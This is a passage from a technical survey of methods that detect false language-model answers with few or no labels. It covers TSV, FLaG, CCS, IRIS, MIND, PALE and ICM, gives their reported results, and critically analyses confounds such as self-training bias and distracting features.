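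With two classes and no entropy term, the solution is to rank the pool by the classifier's probability and label the top fraction w_T as true. Changing the required shares therefore moves the threshold but not the ranking. The next table shows the pseudo-labels, given as the probability of being true, for four invented answers at four values of w_T.

| Answer | Classifier's probability | w_T = 0.25 | w_T = 0.5 | w_T = 0.625 | w_T = 0.75 |
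|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| D | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier alone would label A, B and C true. A required share of 0.5 changes C to false, and a share of 0.25 changes both B and C to false.

The entropy term allows a fast solution, the Sinkhorn algorithm. The best assignment has the form Q_mc = a_m·P_mc^(1/ε)·b_c, and the algorithm finds the factors a and b by repeating two updates:

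a_m ← (1/M) / Σ_c P_mc^(1/ε)·b_c

b_c ← w_c / Σ_m P_mc^(1/ε)·a_m

The first update corrects the total for every answer, which disturbs the class totals, and the second corrects the class totals. The updates converge to the solution if they are repeated enough times. Park and colleagues start with both b factors at 1 and use three rounds. This is too few in the example with w_T = 0.5, where the label of C is still 99% true after three rounds (with its two entries rescaled to add up to 1) and takes nine rounds to fall below 50%. If the classifier's confident predictions are far from the required shares, the published settings enforce those shares only partly.

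### Class shares from 32 answers

TSV takes the class shares from the labelled answers. If 20 of the 32 are true, w_T is 0.625, with a standard error of

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 32) = 0.086

The 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the real share could plausibly be from 46% to 79%. In a pool of 512 answers, that is between 234 and 406 true ones, so the pseudo-labels of 172 answers depend on which 32 answers someone happened to check. The estimate also assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the pool. If editors preferred to check easy questions, the estimate would be too high.

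The next step greatly reduces the effect of a wrong share. TSV keeps only the K answers whose pseudo-label q agrees best with the classifier's probability p, measured by the cross-entropy

−[ q·log p + (1 − q)·log(1 − p) ]

With w_T = 0.5, this is 0.11 for A, 0.22 for D, 0.37 for B and 0.91 for C. If K is 2, TSV keeps A as true and D as false, and it would do the same for every share in the table. When an answer's label changes only because of the required share, the new label conflicts with the classifier's prediction, so the answer comes last in this order. TSV adds the selected answers to the labelled ones and trains v and the prototypes for another 20 passes. The main experiments used K = 128.

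The experiments also suggest that the exact shares matter little. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 84.2% with shares from the labelled answers, 84.3% with the true shares and 83.2% when Park and colleagues assumed equal shares. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the three figures were 85.8%, 85.0% and 84.0%. Park and colleagues also chose labelled answers whose class shares were the reverse of those in the pool, which lowered the AUROC to 82.1% on TruthfulQA and 82.7% on SciQ.

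### The original results

The main tests followed HaloScope's design, including the use of BLEURT ratings to label answers. TSV used 32 labelled answers on TruthfulQA and 64 on the other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. NQ Open is a set of general-knowledge questions. SAPLMA is an earlier probe with three hidden layers. Here it was trained on the unaltered embeddings, with labels for the whole pool.

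| Method | Labels | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | validation only | 70.6% | 76.2% | 76.1% | 62.7% |
| SAPLMA | whole pool | 78.2% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 62.8% |
| TSV | 32 or 64 | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.1% |
| TSV | whole pool | 85.5% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 78.0% |

With 32 labels, TSV came within 1.3 points of its result with full labels on TruthfulQA. On the other datasets the gap was between 1.9 and 3.2 points. With Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, TSV reached 87.3% on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA it reached 79.8%, below the 82.0% that SAPLMA reached with full labels.

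The figure of 32 leaves out the 100 validation answers that Park and colleagues used to choose settings, including the layer for each dataset. A company copying the procedure would therefore have to check 132 answers. It could use all 132 to estimate the class shares, which would halve the margin of error to about 8 points.

TSV's advantage over SAPLMA does not depend on BLEURT. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA fell to 75.1% and SAPLMA's to 70.7%. TSV did not generally do better with larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, it reached 76.6% on TruthfulQA and 75.0% on SciQ, both well below its results with the 8B version. With Qwen-2.5-14B, it did better on SciQ than with the smaller Qwen-2.5 model (89.7% against 82.0%) but worse on TruthfulQA.

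A vector trained on one dataset partly works on others. The one trained on TruthfulQA reached 79.8% on TriviaQA but only 67.9% on NQ Open, where a vector trained on NQ Open itself reached 76.1%.

Park and colleagues also tried the same procedure with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, in place of the vector. LoRA reached 83.6% on TruthfulQA and 82.0% on TriviaQA, slightly below the vector, which has about 800 times fewer trained parameters. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adapting the embeddings to the task rather than from the specific method of adapting them.

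### What the unlabelled pool adds

Park and colleagues tested the vector and the pool separately:

| Trained vector | Pool | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 52.2% | 50.8% | 54.1% | 50.8% |
| no | yes | 52.0% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| yes | no | 80.9% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 71.2% |
| yes | yes | 84.2% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 76.1% |

The vector adds between 20 and 30 points, and the unlabelled pool adds between 3.2 and 4.9. Labelling the entire pool by hand would have added between 4.6 and 6.8 points to the version without the pool, so using the pool unlabelled gave between half and about 70% of that improvement.

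SAPLMA reached 78.2% with ordinary embeddings, so the results near 52% do not mean that those embeddings contain almost no information about truth. Without the vector, only the prototypes are left to train. These start at random and keep 99% of their old value at each update, so after 20 updates the random starting point still has about 80% of the weight. The first row therefore mostly measures how well two random directions separate truthful from untruthful answers. An ordinary probe trained on the same 32 answers, at a well-chosen layer, would be a more informative baseline, but Park and colleagues did not report one. In *PARALLAX* (2026), two probes that use no pool, one of them SAPLMA, came close to their own best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers, which is still about eight times as many as TSV trains on.

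The benefit of the pool also depends on how many answers TSV adds. Park and colleagues varied K and measured the share of correct pseudo-labels among the added answers:

| Answers added | TruthfulQA, correct pseudo-labels | TruthfulQA, AUROC | TriviaQA, correct pseudo-labels | TriviaQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80.9% | – | 80.8% |
| 32 | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 78.3% |
| 64 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 82.8% |
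| 128 | 95.3% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 84.7% | 87.9% | 82.2% |
| 512 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |

On TruthfulQA, adding any number of answers helped, even 512, where 18% of TSV's pseudo-labels were wrong. On TriviaQA, adding 32 correctly labelled answers lowered the AUROC by 2.5 points, and adding 512 raised it by only 0.2. The 3.2-point gain on TriviaQA is the result for the best of five values of K. The runs with the pool also include 20 extra training passes, which may account for some of the improvement.

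### FLaG: ranking pairs within groups

With a single pair of prototypes, a method handles all errors as one kind. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, assume that false answers arise in several ways, such as invented facts or contradictions, and that detecting each takes different evidence. Their method learns to sort answers into 64 latent groups whose meanings are not set in advance.

FLaG describes each answer with seven numbers and three vectors taken from the model's hidden states. The vectors are the last token's state, the mean state over the answer, and the difference between the answer's mean state and the question's. The numbers are the answer's length and six measures of how confidently the model produced each token. A small network combines all ten into one vector, r.

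Every group g has a prototype and a linear score, s_g = w_g·r + b_g. An answer belongs to each group with a weight π_g, which follows the same formula as TSV's class probabilities but with 64 prototypes instead of two. The overall truthfulness score is

s = log Σ_g π_g·exp(s_g)

Ye and colleagues proved that the best possible score has this general form if each class is a mixture of groups. Their bound on the approximation error shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/d), where K is the number of groups and d is the number of entries in the vector r. With about 4,000 entries, going from one group to 64 reduces this factor by only 0.1%, so the case for using many groups rests on experiments. With full labels and Llama-3-8B, using 64 groups instead of one raised the AUROC by 2.9 to 4.6 points on four datasets.

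The first training stage uses labelled answers only. It takes pairs of one true and one false answer and minimises

log( 1 + exp(s_false − s_true) )

which is small when the true answer scores much higher. AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs, so this loss is a smooth version of the quantity that the tests measure. The second stage applies the same loss to unlabelled answers:

1. For each group, select the 32 unlabelled answers with the highest weight π_g.
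2. Rank them by the group's own score, s_g, and take the six highest and the six lowest.
3. Treat each high-scoring answer as true and each low-scoring one as false, and add their pair loss with a weight of 0.05.
4. Update only the groups' linear scores, leaving the prototypes and the network unchanged.

This stage needs no estimate of the class shares, but it always treats six answers in each group of 32 as truer than six others, even if all 32 are true. The groups also overlap heavily on a small dataset. With 20% of the answers labelled, TruthfulQA has about 410 unlabelled answers to fill the 2,048 places in 64 groups of 32. Each answer can fit only one group best, so at least four fifths of the places go to answers that fit another group better.

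The table gives average AUROCs over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP.

| Method | Labels | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaG | all | 76.25% | 73.64% |
| FLaG | 20%, plus the unlabelled rest | 72.40% | 70.23% |
| SAPLMA | all | 73.23% | 70.04% |
| Linear probe | all | 71.28% | 67.96% |

With a fifth of the labels, FLaG lost 3.9 and 3.4 points and roughly matched SAPLMA with all the labels. (TSV did much worse in this comparison than in its original tests.) A fifth of the labels is about 100 answers on TruthfulQA but well over 1,000 on TriviaQA, where TSV used only 64.

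It is unclear from these results how much the unlabelled answers helped, because the tables do not include a run with the same 20% of labels and no unlabelled answers. FLaG's richer description of each answer and its groups could explain the whole result, especially since the loss on unlabelled answers has a low weight.

Ye and colleagues labelled the answers with a large judge model instead of BLEURT. In their audit of 100 answers, the judge agreed with a person on 99% of them, while BLEURT agreed with the person on 65%. If BLEURT is similarly unreliable on the answers in TSV's main tests, many of the training and test labels were wrong.

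### How self-training reinforces mistakes

TSV's second stage is a form of self-training, in which a classifier labels the pool and then learns from its own labels. FLaG's second stage does the same with rankings. Self-training risks confirmation bias, where the classifier trains on its own mistakes and becomes more certain of them.

With the logistic loss, the training step for an answer with predicted probability p and pseudo-label q is proportional to q − p. If q equals p, nothing changes, because the classifier's own predictions contain no new information. If the method rounds a prediction of 70% up to a label of 100%, training raises the prediction whether or not the answer is true. As with HaloScope's second step, any real improvement must come from something else, such as the required class shares or the choice of answers to add.

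Even correct pseudo-labels can strengthen a misleading cue. Suppose a classifier trained on 32 labelled answers relies on two cues, a real sign of truth and the answer's length. Length is a weak cue, since only 20 of the 32 answers are either short and true or long and false. The classifier is most confident where the two cues agree, so the 128 answers it selects are short ones that look true and long ones that look false. Even if every pseudo-label is correct, length now matches the label in 148 of the 160 training answers, or 92.5%. Something like this may have happened on TriviaQA, where adding 32 correctly labelled answers made TSV worse.

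Park and colleagues tested how well TSV tolerates wrong pseudo-labels by flipping some of the correct ones on TruthfulQA. As the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 25%, the AUROC fell from 84.2% to 81.3%, still slightly above the result without the pool. This test may understate the harm from a classifier's own mistakes, which tend to share features and so all push it in the same direction. Flips chosen by the researchers need not follow any pattern, and scattered errors partly cancel out.

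In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) directly compared self-training with training on labels alone in image recognition. They adapted large pretrained image models by training a small number of parameters, much as TSV does, and used six datasets with two label budgets each. For the DINOv2 model adapted with LoRA, labels alone gave an average accuracy of 56.0%, and one round of plain self-training lowered it to 52.9%. In three other combinations of model and training method, self-training raised or lowered the average by about one point.

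The averages combine very different results. For DINOv2 with LoRA and three labels per category, accuracy on scene photographs in 397 categories fell from 59.7% to 45.4%. With two labels per category, accuracy on aerial and satellite images rose from 63.1% to 72.4%. Accuracy also fell with SoftMatch, a more elaborate method that gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight. When Zhang and colleagues used it to continue training models already trained on the labels, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points on all three datasets they tried.

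Keeping only the most confident predictions leaves few answers to learn from, while a looser threshold lets in more errors. Zhang and colleagues avoided this trade-off by using every image and labelling each by a vote among several differently trained models. This raised the average for DINOv2 with LoRA to 61.2%, because the models made different mistakes. Language models that make the same mistakes would gain less from voting.

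### When the pool is not worth using

Unlabelled answers can also make the classifier worse if they come from a different population than the answers it will check. If the log contains mostly sports questions and the company wants to check medical answers, confident pseudo-labels about sport may outweigh the few medical labels during training.

With enough labels, the unlabelled pool may add little. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained a plain logistic regression, with a strong penalty on large weights, on unaltered embeddings. With full labels it reached an average AUROC of 95.2% over three models and three datasets, and they argue that methods such as optimal-transport pseudo-labelling are needlessly complex. But their datasets pair correct answers with incorrect ones written in advance. In a small test on answers that a model had generated itself,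 the direction separating the two classes in the prepared pairs had an AUROC of 47.7%, no better than guessing. The result with full labels is also a poor guide to what to do with only 32. With 200 labels or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results from a probe restricted to three directions than from one that used the whole embedding.

A company could test whether its pool helps by training with and without it and comparing results on held-out labelled answers. With only 100 of these, the standard error of about 5 points calculated earlier is as large as the gains from the pool in TSV's tests. Scoring both versions on the same answers makes the comparison more precise, but the company could still miss a small loss.

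Zhang and colleagues chose their settings by combining seven measures computed only on unlabelled images. The accuracy of the chosen settings was on average 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Several of these measures give higher scores when groupings of the data agree, so they could favour a classifier that detects topics if the pool of answers splits by topic.

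## Finding truth labels from consistency and uncertainty

Negating a statement reverses its truth but leaves its topic unchanged. A detector based on this reversal might therefore avoid separating statements by topic, even when no answers have been checked. Other methods use the model's uncertainty in place of labels, or search for a set of labels that are consistent with each other.

Most of these methods rely on the model itself, so they may not recover the truth. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It then represents the false answer "Sydney" as true, which researchers often call a belief. Another model may have learned that the capital is Canberra and still answer "Sydney" because the user's question suggested it. Confidence is a separate property, because a model can represent the truth with little confidence, for example by giving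 Canberra a probability of 55%, or be highly confident in a misconception.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses negation to look for what a model represents as true. CCS turns each question into two versions that differ only in the last word, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version of each contrast pair is true. A company could build such pairs from its log by adding "Is this answer true? Yes" to one copy of each answer and "Is this answer true? No" to another.

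The model processes both versions, and CCS takes the embedding of each version's last token. To remove the effect of the last word itself, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" embedding from every "Yes" embedding and the average "No" embedding from every "No" embedding. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p_yes and p_no. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

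(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when the probe gives at least one version a probability near 0. The probability that the answer is "yes" is the average of p_yes and 1 − p_no. The next table shows the losses for one pair under four probes.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Probability of "yes" |
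|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

CCS needs both losses because a probe could get zero consistency loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and zero confidence loss by outputting 0 for every statement. The top two rows have the same total loss but opposite answers, so CCS also has the naming problem, and Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever naming did better. They suggest that compound statements could identify the correct naming. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in must be the false one. This requires the probe to classify compound statements as reliably as simple ones.

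CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that half of the answers were "yes", gave 67.2%. Logistic regression with full labels gave 83.7%. The datasets had equal numbers of both answers.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make models give outputs that contradicted the models' beliefs. They put absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from the models imitating falsehoods.

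A simpler method reached almost the same accuracy, 70.1%, without using either loss. It takes the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions by their position along it. This result suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

### Other features that satisfy the losses

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses do not single out truth. Take any property a question may have, such as being about sport, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. A probe with p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h makes both losses zero, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Yet if the property is being about sport, the probe answers "yes" to every question about sport and "no"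 to all the others. A probe can do this by combining the topic with the last word, so topic passes the test of negation after all.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a new probe that sorts the questions that other way and has exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces p_yes and p_no with 1 − p_yes and 1 − p_no on each question where the two sortings disagree. The theorem requires a confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, whereas the original version slightly favours low ones.

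The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the embeddings. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a model classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The simpler methods mostly detected the added word instead. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs predicted the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels worked, so the embeddings still contained the information about the reviews.

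Opinions appear in real logs, unlike random final words. When the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, this happened only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the last word matched the word in Alice's sentence, rather than tracking her opinion as such.

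A further experiment avoided this ambiguity by not stating Alice's opinion on the final question. The prompt showed her choosing the right topic for short texts, except for texts about companies, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

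Burns replies to the objection by arguing that only a few features in a model behave like truth, so a person could examine them all and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Requiring more kinds of logical consistency would not exclude the features that represent these beliefs, because a coherent person's beliefs are consistent too.

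Subtracting the two averages removes the effect of the last word, but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge, so *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. With the random words, this would subtract one average for "Banana" prompts and another for "Shed" prompts, which would remove the difference between them. It could also remove the truth signal if most questions in a cluster had the same answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried the method on some of their harder tests and found that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

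A company can repeat the random-word experiment on its own log without checking any answers, because it knows which word it added to each prompt. If its detector predicts the word, the detector is following whatever feature is prominent. A detector that passes the test could still be following some other distracting feature that the company did not think to insert.

### IRIS: stated confidence as a soft label

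CCS never asks the model for its opinion. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, do ask, and then train a probe on the replies. Their method, IRIS, has four steps:

1. Ask a model to check a statement step by step.
2. Have it state the probability that the statement is correct, and use this number as a soft pseudo-label between 0 and 1.
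3. Take the embedding of the last token of the check, not of the statement itself.
4. Train a small network to predict the pseudo-labels from these embeddings.

Srey and colleagues also considered computing the model's uncertainty from the token probabilities in its check, but the stated numbers were better calibrated.

Some pseudo-labels will be badly wrong, and IRIS limits their influence in two ways. It first mixes each pseudo-label y with the probe's current prediction p to get a training target:

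t = β·y + (1 − β)·p

If the model gives a false statement a probability of 95%, the probe's prediction is 30% and β is 0.8, the target is 82%. IRIS then adds a second term to the usual loss, with the roles of prediction and target reversed:

−[ t·log p + (1 − t)·log(1 − p) ] − φ·[ p·log t + (1 − p)·log(1 − t) ]

The usual loss has the largest gradient on examples where the prediction and target disagree most, which are often the mislabelled ones. The gradient of the reversed term is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest when the probe's output p is near 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The weight φ balances the two terms.

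The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check statements from three collections. True-False contains simple factual claims, HaluEval2 contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions, and HELM contains continuations of Wikipedia articles by six other models. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Labels | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | none | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
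| Best other unsupervised method | none | 87.5% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Probe on the statement (SAPLMA) | all | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Probe on the check | all | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS beat the other unsupervised methods by 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3 percentage points on the three collections. The paper's introduction gives these as relative gains of 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2%. IRIS came within a point of the same probe trained with true labels on the simple claims, but was more than 9 points behind it on HELM. Probes trained with true labels did better with embeddings of the check than with embeddings of the statement on all three collections, so part of IRIS's advantage comes from its input rather than its labels.

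IRIS's lead on HaluEval2 is less certain than it looks. On one of the five topics, IRIS and both labelled probes had the same accuracy, 93.2%, which would happen if 93.2% of the test answers belonged to one class and all three methods assigned every answer to it. Srey and colleagues also set the threshold for SAR, an uncertainty measure and the best competitor on HaluEval2, at the median, so exactly half of the answers were labelled false. If 93% of the answers belonged to one class, that threshold would limit accuracy to about 57%, and SAR reached 57.6%. Reporting AUROC would have avoided both problems.

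Training the probe helps most when the model's stated confidence is poor. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, IRIS was 12% more accurate than the stated confidence. IRIS also needs few training statements, and reached 84.6% accuracy on True-False with 32. In another test, it reached 86.3% with 32 training statements written by Llama, half of them supposedly false. One of the supposedly false statements was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", a motto Google used for many years.

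### Generating labelled examples

IRIS labels existing statements, but a program can also generate new ones and label them automatically. MIND, a 2024 method that Srey and colleagues describe, cuts off a Wikipedia article and has a model continue it. If the names in the continuation match those in the original, MIND labels the continuation as truthful, and otherwise as a hallucination. This can mislabel true statements. In Srey and colleagues' example, a model correctly writes that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal, but MIND labels this a hallucination because the original sentence names something else. A probe trained on such labels may learn to predict whether names match instead of whether statements are true, and in Srey and colleagues' tests, MIND's probe did much worse on other datasets than on the kind it was trained on.

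In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues instead prompt a strong model such as GPT-4o to write a truthful and a hallucinated answer to each question, then use another prompt to filter out poor examples. Their method, PALE, fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of the truthful answers and another to those of the hallucinated ones. It scores a new answer by its distance from the hallucinated Gaussian minus its distance from the truthful one. Each distance is measured relative to that Gaussian's spread in each direction. Under this formula a high score indicates truth, although the paper's explanation is the reverse.

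PALE doesn't have the naming problem because its prompts determine which answers are labelled true and which false. It beat a competitive baseline by 6.55%. However, falsehoods written on request may differ from a model's real mistakes, as the prepared falsehoods seemed to in Lee and colleagues' small test.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

All the methods so far label each answer separately or fit a single probe. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a whole set of labels that predict one another. It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The score of a set of labels is

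U = w·Σ log P(label of answer i | answer i, all other labelled answers) − (number of contradictions)

To compute each probability, ICM puts the other answers and their labels in the prompt as examples and measures the probability that the model assigns to "True" or "False" for answer i. If the labels follow a concept that the model has learned, the examples reveal the concept and the model predicts the remaining label with confidence. Labelling every answer true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The weight w starts at 50.

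Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so ICM improves them step by step:

1. Give a few answers, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another answer, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds more likely.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for the two answers and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T).

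T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on.

ICM also has a way to decide which class is true and which is false. Swapping all the labels leaves the number of contradictions almost unchanged, but the model has learned how the words "True" and "False" are used. In an example from Wen and colleagues, one claim is that "honesty is more harmless than lying", and a matching claim compares correct code with cheating on tests. The model assigns a higher probability to both claims being true than to both being false.

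The next table gives test accuracies for Llama 3 models trained on different labels. The GSM8K task is to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the last task is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
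| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

ICM nearly matched correct labels on three tasks and beat human annotators' labels on Alpaca. In the version of TruthfulQA used here, the model judged answers that came with the dataset rather than its own. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

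Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with labels that had the same accuracy but randomly placed errors. The model learned much more from ICM's labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are largely the model's own misconceptions. ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. In a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

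*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses ICM theoretically as one of several methods that make a model's outputs jointly more likely under the pretrained model. It shows that these methods succeed when the pretrained model's probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data. That condition fails where the model has a firm misconception.

### Harder tests in 2026

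Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), asked how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate search. On GSM8K and Alpaca, they took the model's direct answers, removed contradictions and trained on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels, so these benchmarks are too easy to show that the search is worthwhile.

The TruthfulQA result has a different problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset required two answers to share a label exactly when both were true or both were false, so it used the true labels. If every proposed answer to a question is false and one is obviously so, the rule implies that the others are false too. Some of the 90.9% may come from this leak.

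They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without true labels to check against would not know when to stop. The search is also slow, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling those 256 examples took hours on four powerful processors. Bootstrapping, a simpler method that uses the model's labels from one round as examples in the prompt for the next, labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

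Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping, CCS and related probes, though not ICM itself, on data designed to be harder for these methods. They added distracting features to GSM8K at random. A sentence in which a character agreed with a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2, so the effect seems to depend on how prominent the feature is. On political statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all methods predicted the speaker's political side even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

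Unequal classes are a separate difficulty, and one that matters for a log in which most answers are true. A simplified case shows why CCS might suffer. Suppose that a correct last word shifts the embedding by a vector t and an incorrect one shifts it by −t. If a share α of the statements are true, the average "Yes" embedding contains (2α − 1)·t, which the normalisation subtracts. The variance that remains along t is

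4α(1 − α)·|t|²

This is 36% of its value in a balanced pool when α is 0.9, and only 4% when α is 0.99. As with HaloScope, other features then dominate more easily. CCS did get significantly worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct solutions. But training it only on incorrect solutions didn't make it worse. This simple case can't explain that result, which they also found surprising.

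A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, most of them safe and a few malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 75%. A probe trained on labelled examples from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

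Some statements, such as political opinions, are neither true nor false, so a detector should give them middling scores. But when Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions with solutions to mathematics problems, the opinions got scores about as extreme as the solutions did. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that bootstrapping ended up classing all politically liberal opinions as correct. Logs of model answers also contain opinions and advice, and a high truthfulness score for one of these means little.

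### Confident errors

The methods differ most in how they treat a false answer that the model firmly believes:

| Method | What stands in for labels | What it estimates | A confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation | The most prominent feature that fits, at best the model's belief | Counts as true |
| IRIS | Stated probability after a check | The model's confidence | Gets a high pseudo-label |
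| ICM | Labels that predict one another | The model's concept of truth | Counts as true, with related errors |
| MIND | Names in a Wikipedia article | Agreement with a text | Counts as false if the names differ |
| PALE | Answers that another model writes on request | Resemblance to that model's truthful answers | Detectable if it resembles the invented falsehoods |

Suppose that 300 of the company's 1,000 answers are false. When the model checks them, it rejects 180 of the false answers but firmly accepts the other 120, along with all 700 true ones. A detector that recovered the model's beliefs perfectly would accept 820 answers, of which 85% are true. It would give the 120 confident errors the same score as the true answers, so its AUROC for truth would be 80%. More unlabelled answers would not improve these figures, and more logical checks would not help much, since a model that believes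 Sydney is Australia's capital may also reject Canberra and place the parliament in Sydney.

IRIS can do somewhat better than the model's stated confidence if the model's confident errors have little in common. Their embeddings may then resemble those of other false statements, which have low pseudo-labels, so the probe will tend to classify them as false. If the errors share a feature, such as being popular myths, the probe learns to treat that feature as a sign of truth. MIND and PALE can add information that the model lacks, but only as much as the Wikipedia article or the other model contains.

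Tests compare a detector's output with reference answers, so a low score may mean either that the detector missed the model's beliefs or that it found them and they were wrong. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing what the model believes, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined way to establish this, even with human labels.

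## How the methods compare under common tests

Most results so far come from the papers that proposed the methods, and each paper used its own models, questions and truth labels. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, runs 16 detectors on the same answers. HaloScope did far worse on this benchmark than in its original tests.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

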